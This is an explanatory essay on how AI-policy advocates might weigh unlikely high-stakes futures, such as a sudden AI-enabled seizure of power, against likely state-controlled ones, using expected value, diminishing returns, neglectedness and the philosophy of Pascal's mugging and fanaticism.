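# How advocates should weigh unlikely high-impact futures against likely ones in which governments stay in control

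## The choice an advocate faces when governments will probably stay in control

People trying to influence how advanced artificial intelligence turns out do not know who will control it. Governments may, or a few private companies may, or a small group may use it to take power before anyone can react. Each possibility calls for different preparation, and money spent on one is not available for the others. Dividing effort between likely and unlikely futures is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Climate economists, policy analysts and oil companies have faced versions of it.

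Suppose six people have enough money to work for three years. They know AI policy reasonably well and have friends at two AI companies, but none of them has met a minister. They agree that governments will probably direct advanced AI, but they doubt that six people can do much to sway a government.

The advocates have enough money to do one of four things properly. They could spend the three years trying anyway. They could work on the companies, where they know people, in case the companies stay in charge. They could prepare for a sudden seizure of power with the help of AI, which they think is very unlikely but would be very bad. Or they could do things that would be of some use in any of these futures: train people, publish reliable information, and set up a system for reporting AI accidents.

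### What the group has to estimate

The six are advocates in the broad sense of people, campaigns or funders who try to change an outcome they don't have the power to decide. The outcome they care about depends on AGI, artificial general intelligence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on how a US government project could reduce its own risks, uses the term for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. *An international project to develop AGI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, notes that its definition is much more demanding than what some people mean by the term. People who use a less demanding definition will expect AGI sooner, perhaps before governments have paid it much attention.

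A scenario is one of several distinct ways the future could go, described in enough detail to plan for. The research group Convergence Analysis builds scenarios from uncertain features of the world, such as how soon AGI comes and how hard it is to make safe. Each scenario assigns one value to every feature, so two features with three possible values each give nine scenarios.

Leverage is the good that one more unit of effort would do if a given scenario came about. It does not include how likely the scenario is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) likewise separates the probability of a scenario from the expected impact of a strategy within it, and treats both as necessary for a decision.

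An action's expected value is the sum, over all the scenarios, of each scenario's probability multiplied by the action's value in that scenario. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Petroleum Exploration* (McCullough, 1989) gives an example with oil wells. One prospect has a 60% chance of earning 300 and a 40% chance of losing the 150 it costs to drill, so its expected value is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 150 = 120. This is the average over many such wells, and no single well will earn exactly that amount. Another prospect would earn 400, but it costs 200 and has only a 10% chance of success, so its expected value is −140. Of the four decision rules in *Decision Theory*, a college course page, expected value is the only one that uses probabilities.

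### Three degrees of state dominance

The group's main prediction is state dominance, in which governments make the decisive choices about advanced AI or can overrule whoever does. This includes arrangements that would feel very different to people working at an AI company.

The mildest form of government control is regulation backed by force. Private companies build the systems and make most of the decisions, within limits a government sets and can enforce. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why even a company with AGI might remain under such limits. The government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over, or threaten to, once the company is clearly becoming very powerful. The online essay *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) argues that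 this would take only a couple of armed officials, who turn up at the company and announce that the government wants a part in all consequential decisions. Both arguments depend on the government noticing in time.

The US government has already exercised a milder form of control. In 2026 it directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for release. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in The Cairo Review, it remains unclear who had the authority to make that decision.

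Under soft nationalization the government goes further and gains control over private companies through contracts, orders, licences or shareholdings, without owning them outright. Shareholdings have had the most publicity. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) collects news reports that President Trump planned to meet the heads of AI companies to discuss government stakes, and that OpenAI proposed handing over a 5% stake worth roughly $42.6 billion. A 5% stake alone would not let the government overrule a board. Contracts may give more control. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company wanted to keep its model Claude out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In The Cairo Review's interpretation, both sides accepted that the state should be able to use the model but disagreed about who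 sets the limits.

Writers do not agree on where soft nationalization begins. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships, and contrasts it with "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership. The Cairo Review uses it for a whole path that starts with mandatory reporting, then moves to government permission for risky training runs and releases, then to classified work inside the companies and priority access to their capacity, and finally to seizure if those steps fail or a crisis hits. Reporting and permission look much like ordinary regulation. Officials start to share in running the company at the classified work, so that seems the more useful place to draw the line, though real cases will straddle it.

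In a government-led project, the state makes the main development and deployment decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes a version in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control. Several governments could also run a project together, and Forethought compares a coalition of democracies with a US-only project, a UN-led one, and regulated private enterprise. A government can step in when a private company goes wrong, but no stronger power at home can do the same for a national project. Forethought suggests that other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need.

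Ownership is a poor guide to which of these arrangements a country has. China can already steer its AI companies through registration rules, security reviews, state-owned partners and the allocation of computing power, and The Cairo Review argues that this gives it less need to seize them.

The degree of government control mainly changes whom the six advocates would have to persuade. Regulation involves legislators and agencies, many of which invite public comment, and leaves many decisions to the companies. Soft nationalization shifts decisions towards the officials who write contracts and orders. A government-led project might leave only a few dozen people worth talking to, most of them bound by secrecy rules. The group is pessimistic about persuading such people, but it could be wrong, and its view can be checked against the historical record.

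### Two meanings of "high-impact"

People who prepare for unlikely futures often defend the choice by calling those futures high-impact. They may mean that the outcome would be extreme. If the head of the first company to build AGI outwitted the board and began to ignore the shareholders, they could become what Forethought calls a "de facto dictator", possibly of much more than a company. Or they may mean that the advocate would have unusual influence. If AGI came from the company where the group's friends write the safety policy, six people could make a noticeable difference, even if the stakes were no higher than in any other AGI scenario.

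The two meanings are easy to confuse. A dreadful outcome deserves somebody's attention, but how bad it is gives no evidence that these six people can prevent it. Leverage is roughly the product of how bad the outcome is and how much they can do to prevent it, so if either is zero, leverage is zero.

Greater influence can make up for lower stakes, and Forethought's work on takeover by AI systems gives a way to calculate how much more influence is needed. Forethought estimates that the future people would save by averting a takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027. At the top of that range, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case for the earlier date to offer more leverage.

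The essay *Timelines to what?* separates the importance of the decisions made in a period from an advocate's influence over them, and uses "leverage" only for the influence. It roughly guesses how the total importance of decisions about AI is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. It then assumes that an advocate's work counts three times as much before 2029 as it does from 2029 to 2036, and only a third as much after 2036. When the shares are multiplied by these weights and rescaled to 100%, the years before 2029 rise from 15% to about 44%, and the years after 2036 fall from 40% to about 13%. The period with the smallest share of importance becomes the best one to work on. This reversal comes entirely from the multipliers, which the essay says are quite possibly "totally wrong".

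A tail scenario is one with low probability and extreme stakes or extreme leverage for advocates. A sudden seizure of power clearly has extreme stakes, but the leverage is harder to see because nobody will consult six policy advocates while it happens. They have to contribute earlier, for instance through safeguards that stop any one person from directing a powerful system alone.

### The group's options in numbers

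The group now tries to write down its views. All the numbers in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Programme | State-led (70%) | Company-led (25%) | Sudden seizure of power by a small group (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Company programme | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Tail programme | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Broad programme | 3 | 4 | 6 |

"State-led" covers all three degrees of state dominance. In the company-led future, companies make the decisive choices and governments fail to overrule them or never try. The last column covers takeovers by a few people whom no institution can overrule afterwards, wherever those people started, including officials who use a government project for their own ends.

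Each entry shows how much good the group would do by spending its whole budget on that programme if that future came about. The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. The government programme does just 4 units of good in the state-led future because the group doubts it can persuade officials. It does none in a seizure because the officials it had persuaded would no longer be in charge. The 60 reflects enormous stakes and a small chance of helping. The broad programme (training people, public information, incident reporting) comes second in every column.

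### Planning for the likeliest future

A natural way to use the table is to treat the most probable future as certain and do whatever works best in it. State control is the most probable, at 70%, and the highest entry in its column is 4, for the government programme, so the group picks that. It will then spend three years on people it doubts it can persuade, and if state control doesn't happen, which has a 30% chance, it will have achieved 1 unit of good or none.

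Choosing whatever works best in the likeliest future has some advantages. The group needs to know only which future is likeliest and what works there, and never has to defend a number like 60, which someone with a pet project could easily have made up. Probability ought to count for a lot in any case. Forethought is interested in leverage, but it grants that a much higher probability for one scenario could outweigh differences in leverage. If the six thought state control was 99% likely, they would have hardly any reason to look past the first column of the table.

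Planning only for the most likely result can go wrong, as oil exploration shows. McCullough reports that only 14.7% of exploratory wells in new fields succeeded in 1987, so a company that planned for the most likely result, a dry hole, would never have drilled. Yet at that success rate, exploration pays on average whenever a strike earns more than about 5.8 times what a dry hole costs (0.853 divided by 0.147). Planning for the most likely result ignores how much a strike would earn. McCullough warns against confusing the most likely value with the expected value. The two coincide when outcomes follow the symmetrical bell curve and differ when the distribution is lopsided. It is usually lopsided in oil exploration, and it is very lopsided in the group's table.

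Planning around any single value, even a sensible middle one, can hide what a decision depends on. *Timelines to what?* imagines someone choosing between a policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more useful. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the job gives seven years of work at the ordinary rate and the degree gives five years at 1.4 times that rate, so the two options tie. Replacing the single date with a spread of possible dates puts the degree barely ahead. Weighting the years by how many important decisions fall in them makes the degree win comfortably, but allowing for the greater influence of early work makes it lose.

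Which future is likeliest also depends on how the futures are divided, and this difficulty is separate from the size of the prizes. Suppose one of the six objects that "state-led" combines three quite different situations, and splits the 70% into regulation at 24%, soft nationalization at 24% and a government-led project at 22%. The company-led future, at 25%, is now the likeliest, so under the same rule the group should work on companies, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything. Finer divisions make the problem worse. A study by Kilian and colleagues, which Convergence Analysis reviews, describes the future by 14 features, whose possible values combine into more than 15 million scenarios. Even the likeliest of those could easily be too improbable to plan around. A rule that weighted every column by its probability would avoid this problem, because the three pieces of a 70%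 column still add up to 70%, and each programme's score would stay the same as long as the programme does the same good in all three.

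## Expected value: probability multiplied by leverage

Weighting the columns of the group's table by their probabilities gives each programme's expected value, which is an average over many cases, as it was for the oil wells. Imagine the group facing the same choice a hundred times, with state control in 70 cases, company control in 25 and a seizure of power in 5. The government programme would do 4 units of good in each of the 70 cases, 1 unit in each of the 25 and nothing in the other 5. That makes 305 units, or 3.05 per case. In symbols, with p for a scenario's probability and L for the programme's leverage in it:

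expected value = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃

The group will only choose once, and some philosophers object to counting very small probabilities in full. Taken at face value, the rule gives these results:

| Programme | State-led (70%) | Company-led (25%) | Seizure (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government programme | 2.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 3.05 |
| Company programme | 0.70 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
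| Tail programme | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Broad programme | 2.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 3.40 |

The government programme, which works best in the most likely future, comes last. It would score 3.75 and come first if the group thought it could do 5 units of good with officials instead of 4, because every unit in the state-led column is multiplied by 70%. Units in the seizure column are multiplied by only 5%, so the tail programme needs a large entry there to compete. If that entry fell from 60 to 58, the company programme would overtake it.

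Advocates who agree on every probability can still reach different conclusions, because their leverage depends on who they are. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that people at leading AI companies should focus on scenarios where advanced AI comes very soon, and high-school students on scenarios where it comes later, even if both groups think the two are equally likely.

### How likely a seizure has to be

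The group is surest about its 25% for company control and least sure about the 5%. Call the probability of a seizure q, so that state control has whatever remains of the other 75%. The four expected values become:

- Government: 3.25 − 4q
- Company: 3.25 + 4q
- Tail: 0.5 + 60q
- Broad: 3.25 + 3q

The tail programme scores the same as the company programme when 56q = 2.75, or q is about 4.9%. If q is 3%, the tail programme scores 2.30, the lowest of the four, and the company programme scores 3.37. If q is 10%, the tail programme scores 6.50 and the company programme 3.65.

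So the group's choice depends on whether the chance of a seizure is 5% or slightly less, and nobody can estimate it to a tenth of a percentage point. This imprecision hardly matters near the break-even point, because the two leading programmes do almost equal good there. Larger errors matter more. If the true figure is 3%, choosing the tail programme loses about a third of the good the group could have done, and if it is 10%, choosing the company programme loses more than two fifths.

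### Splitting the budget

The calculation so far puts the whole budget into one programme because it assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first, which is usually false. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how the grantmaker Open Philanthropy allows for this in its global health work. A funder choosing between malaria treatment in Africa and childhood cancer treatment in the United States would start with malaria, where preventive medicine costs about $5 to $6.50 per child per year. It would fund the cheapest opportunities first and move on to costlier ones until the next dollar would save as many lives in either area, and then fund both.

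Applying the same idea to the group's scenarios requires an assumption about how fast returns diminish. A common one is that value grows with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defends this assumption for problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. If a problem might need ten years of work, or a hundred, or a thousand, then each tenfold increase in effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it.

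With logarithmic returns, spending x on a scenario yields L × log x if that scenario happens, and one more dollar adds L/x. If the scenario has probability p, the expected value of that extra dollar is pL/x. The best split makes this value equal across scenarios, because otherwise the group could gain by moving a dollar from one to another. Spending on each scenario must therefore be proportional to pL. For the best programme in each scenario, pL is 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 for the state-led future, 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for the company-led future and 0.05 × 60 = 3.0 for the tail. Dividing by their total gives shares of 34%, 30% and 36%.

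This split depends much less on the doubtful 5% estimate for the probability of a seizure. If the probability falls to 3%, that scenario's share drops from 36% to 25%. Without diminishing returns, its share would have dropped from 100% to zero.

The split ignores spillovers, such as the good that the company programme does in a seizure. It also leaves out the broad programme, which is not the best in any column. If returns instead diminish separately within each programme and spillovers count, the shares are proportional to the four expected values, which gives 23% to government, 26% each to company and tail, and 25% to broad. The broad programme therefore gets either a quarter of the money or none, depending on which of two reasonable readings of "diminishing returns" is used.

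*Timelines to what?* similarly turns its weights into an allocation. It treats its rescaled percentages as a rough target for the AI safety field and suggests that the field is not far off. This target is right if returns are roughly logarithmic. If returns barely diminished, nearly everyone should work on the years before 2029.

A small group also has to consider what everyone else is spending. Suppose the 34/30/36 split were right for the whole field, and others already spent a hundred times the group's budget, with 50% going to state-led futures, 40% to company-led ones and 10% to the tail. The six should then put all their money into the tail, and so should the next thirty groups like them. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends something similar: an individual can focus on only one or two areas, while a large community should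 spread out, with each member looking for the area where they have an advantage over the others.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Leverage is hard to guess directly. Many philanthropists approach it through importance, tractability and neglectedness, which 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. It defines them so that they multiply:

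- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely is worth 1,000 units, that doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and that 50 people already work on it. Each 1% of the problem is worth 10 units, and each 1% of extra effort solves about 0.1% of it. One more person adds 2% to the effort, so that person does roughly 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If 500 people already worked on it, one more would do roughly 0.2 units.

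The newcomer's leverage is two units in a scenario where the problem arises. Multiplying the leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results gives the same sum as before. If the problem arises only in a future with a 5% chance, the newcomer's expected contribution is 0.1 units. Someone who scores a tail scenario as important, tractable and neglected still has to include its probability once, either in the estimate of scale or as a separate factor.

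Oehlsen treats the three factors as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. Lead poisoning shows how they can be used together. Philanthropists spend about 45 cents on it for each year of healthy life lost to it, around a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis. Researchers and the government of Bangladesh cut the share of turmeric samples containing lead from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021, so at least part of the problem was tractable as well as neglected. Without that evidence, the low spending could have meant that nobody knew what to do about lead.

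*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising the 80,000 Hours framework, objects that quantities are uninformative if they cancel out. The arithmetic is right, but such quantities can still be useful, because people can often count who works on a problem and guess what doubling the effort would achieve, even when they have no idea what one more person would add. The essay is more persuasive about the cases in which neglectedness is misleading.

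Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield nothing until the last piece is in place. If success takes a fixed amount of work, the first hour and the last contribute equally, and joining early brings no advantage. Legislation can work this way too, since a bill that gets 40 of the 51 votes it needs fails. Good opportunities also run out more slowly in large problems than in small ones. The essay compares building a robust system of global governance with eliminating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. A thousand people could exhaust the easy work on schistosomiasis but would barely have started on global governance.

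Counting the people who work on an issue causes advocates the most trouble when some of those people work against each other. Some climate campaigners support nuclear power and others oppose it, but a simple headcount counts both groups as progress on the climate. A fight over AI regulation would likewise look crowded if two well-funded sides were deadlocked, although a few extra people might decide the outcome.

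A problem may also be neglected because everyone who looked at it found nothing useful to do. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others ignore a problem for bad reasons, such as not valuing the people it would affect. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, it assumes that at least $1 million is going towards any problem. This also avoids the division by zero that the definition would require if nobody had worked on a problem. Its scores for personal fit can change the result by a factor of 100, enough to outweigh a large difference in neglectedness. For six people with friends at two AI companies, personal fit could matter more than how many others work on company policy.

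These estimates are too rough to rank options that are close together. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when its scores differ by at least four points, which on its scale means a factor of 100. The group's best programme beats its worst by only 15%.

### When early scenarios get less work

The framework usually counts the resources that a problem has now, but leverage depends on all the resources it will have received by the time somebody needs the solution. Cotton-Barratt, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used this point to compare work on scenarios in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work on scenarios in which it takes 20 to 70 years. In 2015 almost everyone thought the later period much more likely.

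Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios. One compares the probabilities of the two scenarios. Another compares how well people can aim their work today, since it is easier to see what will help with a problem that is close. The last compares the total resources that each problem will eventually receive, which with logarithmic returns is the same as comparing how much one extra unit would add. A few researchers at the institute supplied estimates, and the medians gave:

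0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The early scenario was less than a quarter as likely as the later one, but an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, mainly because other people would have decades to start working on the later problem.

Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work. Total effort on each problem grows exponentially, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the problem has to be solved, however late that is. Future resources therefore no longer give the early scenario an advantage, and the comparison depends on the ratio of work done so far on the two problems. With a median estimate of 3 for that ratio, the value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable.

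Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. The inputs were at least as uncertain as the choice of model. Combining the lowest estimate for every ratio in the first model gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. The report also warns that the results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that an unlikely scenario can deserve serious effort if few people will have time to work on it.

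The six advocates can apply the same reasoning to their own problem. They think a seizure of power is one fourteenth as likely as state control, so work on it has to do more than 14 times as much good to be worth more. In their table, the ratio is 60 to 4, or 15. Part of Cotton-Barratt's argument applies here, because perhaps hardly anyone is preparing for a seizure. The advantage of seeing clearly what will help probably doesn't apply, since the group knows far more about how governments regulate companies than about how someone might use AI to take control of a country.

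The assumption that work attracts more work came from an earlier discussion of how to time different kinds of work. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because the researcher may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Other work is more valuable the earlier it happens, such as changing a movement's direction or acquiring skills or influence. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later, although Ord adds that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

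By this reasoning, distant risks favour building resources that advocates can redirect, such as money, political influence and trained people. That supports the group's broad programme, if there is time for it to pay off. In 2014 Ord used surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's median date for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, with about a one in five chance that it comes within five years. A project that needs five years to pay off, such as a book, therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord also gives a 10% chance that such AI comes within three years, so a three-year training programme that paid off only at the end would keep about 90%.

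Direct work may still be the better choice now, because fewer people are working in the field than will be later, and Ord thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that an advocate whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

### Changing which scenario occurs

The calculations above treat the probabilities as fixed, but advocates may also try to change them. Let v be the value of the whole future if a given scenario occurs. The expected value of the future is the sum of p × v over the scenarios, and an action can improve it through either factor:

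gain = sum of (p × change in v) + sum of (v × change in p)

The first term covers making a scenario go better if it happens, and the second covers making good scenarios more likely. The changes in probability must add up to zero, because any probability added to one scenario is taken from the others.

Suppose a state-led future is worth 100 and a seizure of power 20, in new units that measure the whole future. Moving one percentage point of probability from the seizure to the state-led future gains 0.01 × (100 − 20) = 0.8. A seizure has a 5% chance, so to gain as much by improving what happens after one, the group would have to raise the value of that future by 16, from 20 to 36. The state-led future has a 70% chance, so raising its value by about 1.1 would achieve the same gain.

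The gain from making one future more likely depends on which future becomes less likely. If a company-led future is worth 90, persuading a government to take control moves probability between two futures of nearly equal value, so a full percentage point gains only 0.1. Suppose that concentrating AI in a government project also makes it easier for a few officials to misuse it, and that the same campaign shifts a fifth of a percentage point from company control to a seizure of power. That shift loses 0.002 × (90 − 20) = 0.14, so the campaign does slightly more harm than good even though it made government control more likely.

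Forethought divides work on AI takeover in the same way. The value of reducing the risk is the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. The value of improving that future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. A dangerous scenario can therefore be a good one to focus on for people trying to prevent takeover, but a poor one for people trying to improve the future without it, since a takeover is more likely to waste their work.

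Some projects do both, and the two terms then leave out a small interaction. Suppose a project raises the chance of avoiding a takeover from 80% to 81% and the value of the resulting future from 100 to 102, and a takeover is worth nothing. The total gain is 2.62, while the two terms are 1.0 and 1.6, which add up to 2.6. The remaining 0.02 is the extra percentage point of probability multiplied by the increase of 2 in value.

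The group can also include prevention in its original table, as long as the columns describe what would happen without the group. Cutting the chance of a seizure from 5% to 4% prevents one in five seizures. Preventing one gains 80, so the leverage in the seizure column is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, and 5% of 16 is again 0.8. Much of the benefit of the tail programme's safeguards comes from prevention. If the group's entry of 60 already includes it, adding a separate term for the change in probability would count the same benefit twice.

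## Small probabilities and extreme outcomes: how much they should count

The tail programme ranked first among the group's options because, under expected value, a 5% chance of doing 60 units of good counts the same as doing 3 units for certain. Few people object to this at 5%, but the same multiplication makes a one-in-a-trillion chance worth taking if the good it might do is large enough, and many philosophers think no sensible rule could imply that. If they are right, the six advocates need to know how small a probability has to be before multiplying stops making sense, and whether their own plans depend on probabilities that small.

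### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun and so tries to persuade the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. It holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 expected happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Because Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000 and always maximizes expected value, he hands over the wallet.

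Pascal could have kept his wallet by letting the probability fall as the promise grew. Earlier in the dialogue he does this with money: he gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000 livres. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise rose, no promise would be big enough to persuade him. But his certainty that the mugger won't deliver would then have to keep rising without limit. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that if Pascal gives any fixed chance, however small, to the mugger being able and willing to deliver whatever finite amount he promises, the mugger can raise the offer until its expected value exceeds that of the wallet's contents.

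Fanaticism is the view that a large enough prize at any probability above zero is better than a certain modest good. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it more exactly as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. Ranking options by expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is enough. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people is better than saving one person for certain.

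### The devil's bets

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. This seems a good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers ten times as many years again for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and keeps making offers like this.

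| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, yet after 50,000 of them the person will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value risky prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that all three are unattractive. A reckless theory implies that the whole sequence of trades is worth making; recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that at least one trade is not worth making, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. A non-transitive theory abandons the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then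 A is better than C. Someone who follows it could approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, so they might pay for each trade and then pay again to return to the start.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show that timidity, which sounds like ordinary caution, is odd. One ticket in ten wins, and a win saves 1,000 lives. Someone offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance that the mechanism fails after a win and saves only 999. The new raffle is plainly better. The next change raises the prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a failure saves nobody, and the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who is timid about such odds may have to prefer the original raffle to the last one, however many lives the last one could save, and so reject at least one of the thousand improvements.

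Fanaticism has problems too. Suppose a gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A fanatic would therefore give up any prize they had just won to play again. Fanatics also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, which for them makes religion or speculative physics more important than anything an AI advocate could do. Beckstead and Thomas leave open whether to accept fanaticism.

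### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the bets. Intuition is the main evidence against fanaticism, and Wilkinson argues that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in 1,000,000.

The positive case includes an argument about scale. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain, but can be better than saving one person. Multiplying the lives in the one-person comparison by 1,000 gives a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1,000 times as many as before. The person now has to switch to the certain option, even though the structure of the choice hasn't changed.

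The person could avoid this inconsistency by refusing the gamble even against the smallest certain benefit. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results less believable than fanaticism. People who already accept that saving another life matters less when many have already been saved won't be much troubled by the argument from scale.

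### Uncertainty about everything else

Stochastic dominance is another way to compare gambles, and it doesn't use expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 or 2 dominates one with equal chances of 0 or 1, because it has a two-thirds chance of reaching at least 1, compared with one half, and only it can reach 2. Anyone who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities seems to have no reason to choose the dominated option.

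Dominance alone doesn't settle Pascal's mugging, since the certain option is more likely to reach a small gain and the gamble is more likely to reach a huge one. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance does settle many such cases once people account for their uncertainty about the value of everything else in the world. A certain gain of one life helps the world reach a given total only if everything else falls just short of it, which is very unlikely if the range of possible totals is enormous. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous prize helps in a thousandth of the cases where everything else falls short by up to the size of the prize. With enough background uncertainty, the gamble becomes more likely than the certain gain to reach any given total, so it dominates.

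Wilkinson reports that, for one family of distributions, the uncertainty is wide enough for the gamble to dominate if its scale is at least the certain gain divided by the probability of the prize. If the certain gain is one life and the probability is one in a billion, the scale must be at least a billion lives. Wilkinson also reports that Tarsney thinks reasonable people are uncertain enough about life on other planets for the argument to work at probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower. At still smaller probabilities the gamble may no longer dominate, in which case nobody is obliged to take it. Tarsney's approach therefore keeps most of what is attractive about expected value without requiring people to obey every mugger. It works only if they care about the total value of the universe, including parts they cannot affect.

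Wilkinson uses the same mathematics against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose they judge a long shot no better than a safe option, but are suitably uncertain about how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Dominance may then require them to prefer the long shot. That preference seems irrational, because they know they would return to their original view if they learned exactly how much good happened there, whatever the amount.

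The argument is now somewhat weaker. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines it alongside a similar one from Beckstead and Thomas. Kosonen draws on Russell's work to show that stochastic dominance conflicts with the principle that distant events that a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to it, so anyone who accepts dominance, including fanatics, has to give up that principle. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that the problems with moderation either affect only its less plausible versions or affect fanaticism too. If so, consistency alone gives people little reason to become fanatics.

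### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to refuse Pascal's mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people should do this regardless of the stakes, because anyone who always maximizes expected value could needlessly end up poor and close to death. Nicholas Smith holds that ignoring such probabilities is permissible but not required.

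Proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities vary enormously. Kosonen reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because sensible people disregard the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the figure can reasonably differ between people. Under Monton's threshold, Pascal could refuse the mugger, since he gave the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word. If he had thought that ten times more likely, he would have had to hand over his wallet.

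None of these thresholds affects the group's table. A threshold above 5% would, because it removes the seizure column. The tail programme's score then drops from 3.50 to 0.50, and the company programme leads at 3.20, ahead of the broad programme at 3.10 and the government programme at 3.05. Dividing by 0.95, so that the remaining probabilities add up to 100%, raises all the scores slightly but doesn't change their order. But a threshold that high would be absurd in most of life, since it would mean ignoring a 4% chance that a plane will crash when deciding whether to board it.

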